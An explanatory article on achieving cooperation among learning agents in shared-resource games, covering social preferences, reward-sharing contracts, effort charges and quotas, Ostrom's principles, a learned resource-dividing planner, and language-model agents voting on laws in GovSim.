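rᵢ − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average)

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2, and agent i has 4 apples while two others have 10 and 1. One agent is 6 ahead of i and the other is 3 behind. Averaged over the two other agents, these gaps are 3 and 1.5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6. A dislike of being ahead can lead an agent to do its share of the cleaning, and a dislike of being behind gives it a reason to punish agents that take more.

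Both terms need to know what the other agents earn, which real agents often can't observe. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) avoids this by having agents send each other suggested actions, which works only if the suggestions are honest. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has each agent learn to predict its own reward and apply the same prediction to what it sees happening to the others. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 can then credit another agent with 1 when it sees that agent eat one.

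### Higher totals, unequal shares

Mohamed and colleagues tested these agents in Clean Up in groups of three, five and seven, and compared them with ordinary PPO agents and with agents that could see the others' true rewards. The table gives the average total reward over eight runs, with the poorest agent's reward in brackets.

| Agents' preference | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
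| None | 373 (48) | 248 (5) | 313 (5) |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,010 (0) | 1,530 (0) | 2,609 (0) |
| Prosocial, estimated rewards | 768 (173) | 1,286 (83) | 1,953 (34) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 820 (216) | 964 (96) | 345 (11) |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 664 (160) | 1,353 (252) | 1,006 (100) |

Agents without a social preference collected an average of 124 apples each in groups of three, 50 in groups of five and 45 in groups of seven. But the 95 percent intervals on the group totals are about plus or minus 200 apples, so the totals show no clear trend. The results are also not perfectly comparable, because the researchers chose some settings for a high total and others for an even division.

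Prosocial agents that saw the true rewards avoided the usual decline, collecting an average of 337 apples each in groups of three and 373 in groups of seven. But at every group size, at least one agent got nothing. In the groups of five, the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning. A prosocial term gives agents a reason to clean for others but no share of the apples those others collect, whereas reward exchange would have given the cleaners part of the others' reward.

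Inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards divided the work best. In groups of five, each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They also counted what another agent was likely to earn soon, so a cleaner no longer looked poor just before the apples grew. But agents without memory collected nothing when they could see only a small part of the map.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents with no social preference collected 211 in total, while prosocial agents that saw the true rewards collected 657. One prosocial agent collected about 560 of the 657, and the other six averaged 16 each, roughly half the selfish agents' average. This resembles the arrangement in which one good picker works the orchard while the rest stand aside. It is efficient, but an agent would be unlikely to choose it unless it knew it would be the picker.

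Some of the improvement in this game may not come from caring about others. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose extra term depended only on their own reward. These agents collected 302, and the poorest of them did better than the poorest agent under any of the social preferences.

With nine agents in Commons Harvest, all but one of the methods with a social term collapsed, with average totals from −1,720 to −12,818. Overharvesting alone can't produce a negative total. In this version of the game, firing the beam costs an agent 1 and being hit costs 50, so the agents must have lost far more by fighting than they gained from apples. The researchers suggest that an inequity-averse agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they did not test this, and it doesn't explain why prosocial agents fought too. A few very bad runs can also dominate such averages.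 For example, inequity-averse agents in groups of seven averaged −1,935, with an interval of more than 4,500 either way.

A different weakness, poor performance in larger groups, appeared in Escape Room, a game in which at least half of the agents must each lose 1 unit of reward by pulling a lever so that the rest can leave and earn 10. One of the new methods uses the others' estimated outcomes to adjust how strongly an agent reinforces its own actions. Because it averages over all the others, the effect on any one of them counts for less in a larger group. Prosocial agents trained this way reached 93 percent of the best total reward with five agents, 69 percent with ten and none of it with twelve.

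### Why a selfish agent would agree

A researcher who controls all the agents can set s or add a social preference. Agents with different owners have to agree to share, and a selfish agent will agree only if it expects to gain.

It can't gain by sharing alone in the static fishery. If one agent promises to keep only a fraction t of its catch and gives the rest equally to the others, they fish a little less, because they now lose something when its catch falls. In the new equilibrium the agent keeps

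tK/(N + t)²

which falls as t falls. With ten agents and K = 100, an agent that gives away a fifth of its catch ends up with 0.69 instead of 0.83. The others respond, but too weakly to repay the gift.

A gift can instead reward restraint. Willis and colleagues cite earlier work that added a gift action to a tragedy of the commons, so that agents could send each other rewards as they played. In the fishery, suppose one of the ten selfish agents considers giving another some of its reward to cut its effort from 9.1 units to 5. If the others kept their effort the same, the restrained agent would lose only 0.17 and each of the others would gain 0.37. But the other nine do better by fishing more, so they raise their effort to 9.5 units each. Each then gains only 0.08, and the restrained agent loses 0.35. No single agent would give up 0.35 to gain 0.08. Together the nine gain 0.68, which is enough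 to cover the loss, but each would prefer the others to make the gift.

A formal contract can solve this by binding everyone at once. Some contracts attach payments to particular actions, such as a fine for taking the last apple in a patch. Willis and colleagues point out that the parties may then have to specify what happens for every combination of actions in every situation. A contract for reward exchange needs to specify only one number, s, which the agents agree on before they start.

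If all ten agents in the fishery sign a contract with s = 1/10, each gets 2.5 instead of 0.83. But an agent gets even more if the other nine sign without it. The nine then fish as a single agent would, like the coalition in the fish war, so the outsider gets 11.1 while each signer gets 1.2.

The agents could agree that the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. Each would then have to choose between 2.5 and 0.83, and would sign. But if one refuses, the other nine do better by making a new contract among themselves, since 1.2 is more than 0.83. An agent that foresees this has a reason to refuse, so the condition works only if the other nine can't abandon it.

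An agent's willingness to sign therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with the two-player game of Chicken. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, but a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4. A player that is confident the other will cooperate anyway has no reason to accept an agreement that leaves it with 3.

Unequal agents have further reasons to disagree. In one of Willis and colleagues' examples, one player's rewards are three times as large as the other's. A contract that makes both cooperate can leave them with equal amounts, and the richer player could reasonably object. An agent that guards its part of the orchard would have even less to gain from equal sharing, since nobody else is depleting its apples.

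Agents that want a contract still need rewards they can share and a way to enforce the agreement. The rewards must be transferable and worth the same to everyone, which is true of money but not necessarily of a score inside a training algorithm. Courts can enforce agreements between companies, and programs on a blockchain can make payments automatically. Artificial agents might also let each other inspect their code before they start. In their 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues propose that fishing nations exchange part of their profits, so that each has less to gain from overfishing and more to gain from healthy stocks elsewhere. Such a treaty would need reliable profit figures, because a country that underreported its profits would keep more than its agreed share.

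## Charges, quotas and rules of access

A team reward or a sharing contract changes whose harvest an agent is rewarded for. Fishing authorities usually let people keep pursuing their own catch, but charge them for fishing, limit what they may take, or decide who may fish. A designer can do the same with learning agents.

### A charge on effort

In the static fishery, suppose that each agent pays a charge of t for every unit of effort. Its income is then

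e(1 − E/K) − te

Each of N identical agents does best with an effort of K(1 − t)/(N + 1), while the best effort for the group is K/(2N) each. Setting the two equal gives

t = (N − 1)/(2N)

The charge equals what the other agents lose when one agent adds a unit of effort at the group's best level of effort. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A lone agent pays nothing because it harms nobody else. The charge is 0.25 for two agents and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the group grows.

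All large groups therefore need nearly the same charge. If it stays at 0.45 while a group grows from ten to a hundred agents, the total catch remains above 99 percent of the best possible. When agents share rewards instead, the fraction each can keep has to shrink about tenfold over the same range. Small errors in the charge also reduce the total catch only slightly. With ten agents, a charge of 0.35 or 0.55 still gives 97 percent of the best total.

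The agents themselves would object to the charge. At the best level of effort, each catches K/(4N) but keeps only K/(4N²) after paying. With K = 100:

| Agents | Charge per unit of effort | Catch per agent | Income after the charge | Income with no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

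Ten agents that overfish get 0.83 each, more than three times the 0.25 each has left after paying the charge. They gain from the charge only if they get the money back, which adds 2.25 each and raises their income to 2.5 each.

Refunding each agent exactly what it paid would cancel the charge. If the designer instead fixes the refund at 2.25 each in advance, an agent can't change its refund by fishing more or less, so an extra unit of effort still costs it 0.45. The designer could also divide the revenue equally. Each of ten agents then recovers a tenth of its own payment, which lowers the effective charge to 0.405. Under equal division, a charge of 0.5 corrects for this in any group of two or more, so the designer doesn't need to know how many agents there are.

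A tax on the catch would not reduce fishing in this fishery. If the designer takes half of every catch, an agent's income halves at every level of effort, so its best effort stays the same. Such a tax does reduce fishing when effort itself lowers an agent's reward. A flat charge per apple in Commons Harvest fails for the same reason, because it lowers the value of an apple now and of the apples that would grow later by the same proportion. The designer has to charge for the harmful picks specifically. In the 2017 example with five agents, an agent gains 0.2 by picking one of three apples near an empty site, so any charge above 0.2 on that pick makes it a net loss. To set such charges, the designer has to know how apples regrow and see which ones each agent takes.

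A charge also helps a learning agent because it comes at the moment of the harmful action. The agent doesn't have to connect its picking with a shortage a hundred steps later, and unlike a team reward, the charge adds no noise from the other agents.

### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the rule-maker must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on effort | Each agent's effort and the harm it does | The charge no longer fits the stock, or the agents don't get the money back |
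| Quota | The state of the stock and each agent's effort or catch | The rule-maker overestimates the stock, or agents hide what they take |
| Cap on the number of agents | Who has permission, and how much each can harvest | Those who remain harvest more |
| Private territories | Who is harvesting where | The resource crosses borders, or some territories are richer |
| Sanctions between agents | Who broke the rule | Nobody wants to pay for punishing, or agents punish the wrong one |

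An effort quota of K/(2N) leads to the same catch as the charge. With ten agents and K = 100, each agent may use 5 units of effort and will use all of them, because it would fish more if allowed. But a quota and a charge have different effects when the fishery changes.

If the fish grow half as fast, K halves. The best total effort falls from 50 to 25, and a charge of 0.45 leads the agents to exactly that level. The quota has no effect, because selfish agents would use only 4.5 units each, and under it the group gets a third of the best possible catch. If growth stays the same but the waters can support only half as many fish, the best effort is still 50, so the quota remains correct. The charge is far too high for the smaller catches, and the agents fish so little that they again get only a third of the best total.

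A quota on catch is riskier than one on effort, because the permitted catch doesn't shrink with the stock. In the GovSim lake, for example, a total quota of 50 tons a month is sustainable if the lake starts full, at 100 tons. If it starts at 98, taking 50 leaves 48, which doubles to 96. The shortfall doubles every month, and the lake is empty in the sixth. A quota of half the stock would have kept the stock at 98 indefinitely, but somebody would have to measure it every month.

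If a rule limits only the total catch, agents still have a reason to race for a share of it. Individual quotas prevent the race, but then someone has to check every agent's catch.

A cap on the number of agents is easier to enforce, since the rule-maker only has to recognise who has permission. It works well as long as the agents can't do too much damage at full effort. If ten agents that could each manage at most 5 units learned to manage 8, the cap would have to fall to six to keep the total within the original 50 units, and the other four agents would get nothing.

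With private territories, nobody has to count catches, because an owner that overharvests mainly harms itself. Territories work less well if fish swim between them. In Commons Harvest, an agent that picks near a border may slow regrowth in its neighbour's patch. The division can also be very unequal. In one case, the first agents to learn to guard a region took most of the apples.

Sanctions leave enforcement to the agents. If ten agents have agreed on 5 units of effort each, one that raises its effort to 27.5 gains 5.1 in that round. To deter this, a fine has to exceed 5.1 if the others always catch the cheat, or 51 if they catch it one time in ten. A fine of 51 is twenty times what an honest agent earns per round.

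Some agent also has to do the punishing, and each would rather leave it to another. When one agent cheats, each of the other nine loses 1.1 in that round, or about 10 in total. If one of them gives up 2 to punish the cheat and this prevents one more such round, the nine gain about 8 between them, but the punisher loses 0.9. The agents with a beam didn't have this problem, because removing a rival brought them more apples, but they had no reason to target the rivals that overharvested.

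### What lasting commons have in common

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared commons that their users had long sustained with others that had failed. She found no specific rules that explained success everywhere, so in 1990 she proposed eight more general principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these against 77 cases, including forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without some of the conditions.

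| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |

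These figures don't prove that the conditions caused the success. Many case descriptions left out some of the conditions, so each row covers a different set of cases. Cause and effect can also run the other way. One of the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that Indian villages with forest guards had forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after their forests had deteriorated.

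In one forest in Nepal, users paid two guards and supervised them. In another, local authorities paid the guards and users had no say over their work. Guards who don't benefit from a healthy forest have little reason to be thorough, and overuse was becoming a problem in the second forest by the end of the study.

Some rules make monitoring take almost no effort. Farmers in a Peruvian irrigation system finish watering one section of land before starting the next, so anyone who takes water out of turn is easy to notice. A shared signal for when to fish could help agents in the same way, if they can see who is fishing.

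Clear limits on who can use the resource matter for charges as well. If every newcomer to a fishery gets an equal share of the refunded charges, the refund attracts more newcomers and each share shrinks. Critics of Ostrom's principle point out that a boundary can be too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, have overlapping zones and negotiate access as conditions change, though they don't let everyone in.

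Small first penalties may suit learning agents because a learner's first offence, unlike a person's, may be only one of its random trials. A small fine can teach it not to overharvest, while a very large one might teach it to avoid harvesting altogether.

Ostrom also tested sanctions in the laboratory with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. When people could pay to fine each other, they overharvested less but spent much of the gain on fines. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning about 90 percent of the maximum possible even after subtracting the fines. Most learning agents in the orchard have no way to agree like this on what counts as an offence.

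### A planner that divides the pools

A rule can also determine how a group divides what it produces. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a program, the planner, to do this for 50 simulated individuals in a network. Each individual shares its own pool with about four neighbours and also belongs to each of theirs. At every step it either puts part of its resources into these pools or keeps everything. The contents of each pool grow by up to 50 percent, and the planner divides them among the pool's members. Like the simulated users who chose AI assistants, the individuals tend to copy peers that do better, here their neighbours, rather than learn from reward.

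Here an agent helps by giving something back instead of leaving it in place, but most of the benefit still goes to others. Suppose everyone has exactly four neighbours and 20 units. A contributor puts in 12.5 units, which grow to 18.75. If each pool divides its contents equally among its five members, the contributor gets back only 3.75 of those units. In the simulations, equal division reduced both contributions and resources to almost nothing.

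If the pools distribute resources in proportion to contributions, the contributor gets back the full 18.75. Under this rule, about half of the individuals kept contributing. The rest stopped, received nothing and used up what they had. An individual with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to contribute, so those that fell below that level could not start again. Inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65.

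The planner's reward was the average resources that individuals held at the next step. In 200-step tests on networks with a few highly connected members, nearly everyone contributed and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. Most of the remaining inequality arose because well-connected members belong to more pools. The coefficient was still 0.28 when Oin and colleagues forced everyone to contribute and divided each pool equally.

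The planner was hard to train. In eight training runs without guidance from hand-written rules, it never brought contributions above 90 percent. When it also learned to imitate three such rules early on, it succeeded in seven of eight runs. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, its results worsened on two of the four network types.

A simpler rule based on the planner did well on all four. It combines payment by contribution, equal division and a share for the individual at the centre of the pool, with weights that depend on how rich the pool's members are and how many neighbours that individual has. Payment by contribution usually has the largest weight. In a version for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, equal division had a weight of 40 percent in the poorest pools and at most 12 percent elsewhere. Cox and colleagues report a similar practice in irrigation communities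 in the Taos Valley of New Mexico, which normally allot water by the amount of land a member owns but make sure in a drought that everyone has enough to survive.

The planner has an easier task than a fishing authority would. It sees everyone's resources and contributions, and the individuals only copy each other, so none of them looks for ways to exploit the planner. The simpler rule also worked in networks of other sizes, but a larger network hardly changes how many individuals share each pool, so the study doesn't show how the rule would work as more agents drew on the same pool.

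### Five agents that write their own laws

Rehm let the agents make the rules themselves in GovSim-SelfGovern, the variant of GovSim in which each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round for twelve rounds. The agents discuss the situation and propose laws as short Python programs. The game tests each law on a copy of the current state, and the agents vote on those that pass. A law with a majority then runs automatically in every later round. It can limit catches, take back part of an excessive catch, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. Laws can read the stock and each agent's last catch, so monitoring and enforcement are automatic and the agents only have to choose good rules.

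Rehm ran each of the eight models five times in the lake described earlier and in two others whose capacity shrank.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the final capacity | Needed by five agents | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

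The first lake had enough fish for everyone, so every failure came from the agents' rules or behaviour. The improvement with laws is only weak evidence that laws help, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Some agents starved because they caught too little, not because they overfished. Without laws, agents based on Mistral Large 3 never caught more than the lake could replace, yet on average more than three of the five starved while the lake was full.

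The second lake could also support all five agents, but only if they saved some of the early surplus, so they had to adopt a good rule before the shortage began. Laws made no difference to how often they did this.

In the third lake, no limit on catches could keep five agents fed for long, because 28 tons a round is enough for exactly four. The game rejected any limit that would leave an agent with less than 7 tons, including its savings. The group had to find other resources, remove a member or let someone starve. But this shortage explains the loss of only one agent, and most of the groups that failed also overfished. In 30 of the 40 runs with laws, the group did not last twelve rounds, and the agents caught more than the sustainable amount in 58 percent of rounds.

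Rehm then gave the groups at the third lake a shared reserve of 100 tons. That would cover a shortfall of 7 tons a round for all twelve rounds, so a law distributing the reserve could have saved everyone. But only eleven of 40 groups avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. When the agents could reason for longer but had no reserve, eleven groups also avoided starvation, and all of them removed members.

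Without that extra reasoning, the agents often proposed removing someone but rarely approved it. Across the three lakes, laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. In a separate test, agents voting on versions of the same law approved it 8 percent of the time when it removed a named agent at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come only in a later crisis. A cap on the number of agents is therefore hard to adopt by vote when the voters know whom it will exclude.

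The timing of laws mattered too. At the third lake, in the versions where agents voted, 30 groups passed no law before the fourth round. None of them avoided starvation, though groups that acted early may also have been better at managing the lake in other ways.

Some of the laws the agents adopted didn't work. In one run with the reserve, a law was meant to top up the savings of poor members, but its author had forgotten to deduct the payments from the reserve. The law passed its test because nobody was poor at the time. Later, whenever a payment was due, the game cancelled it.
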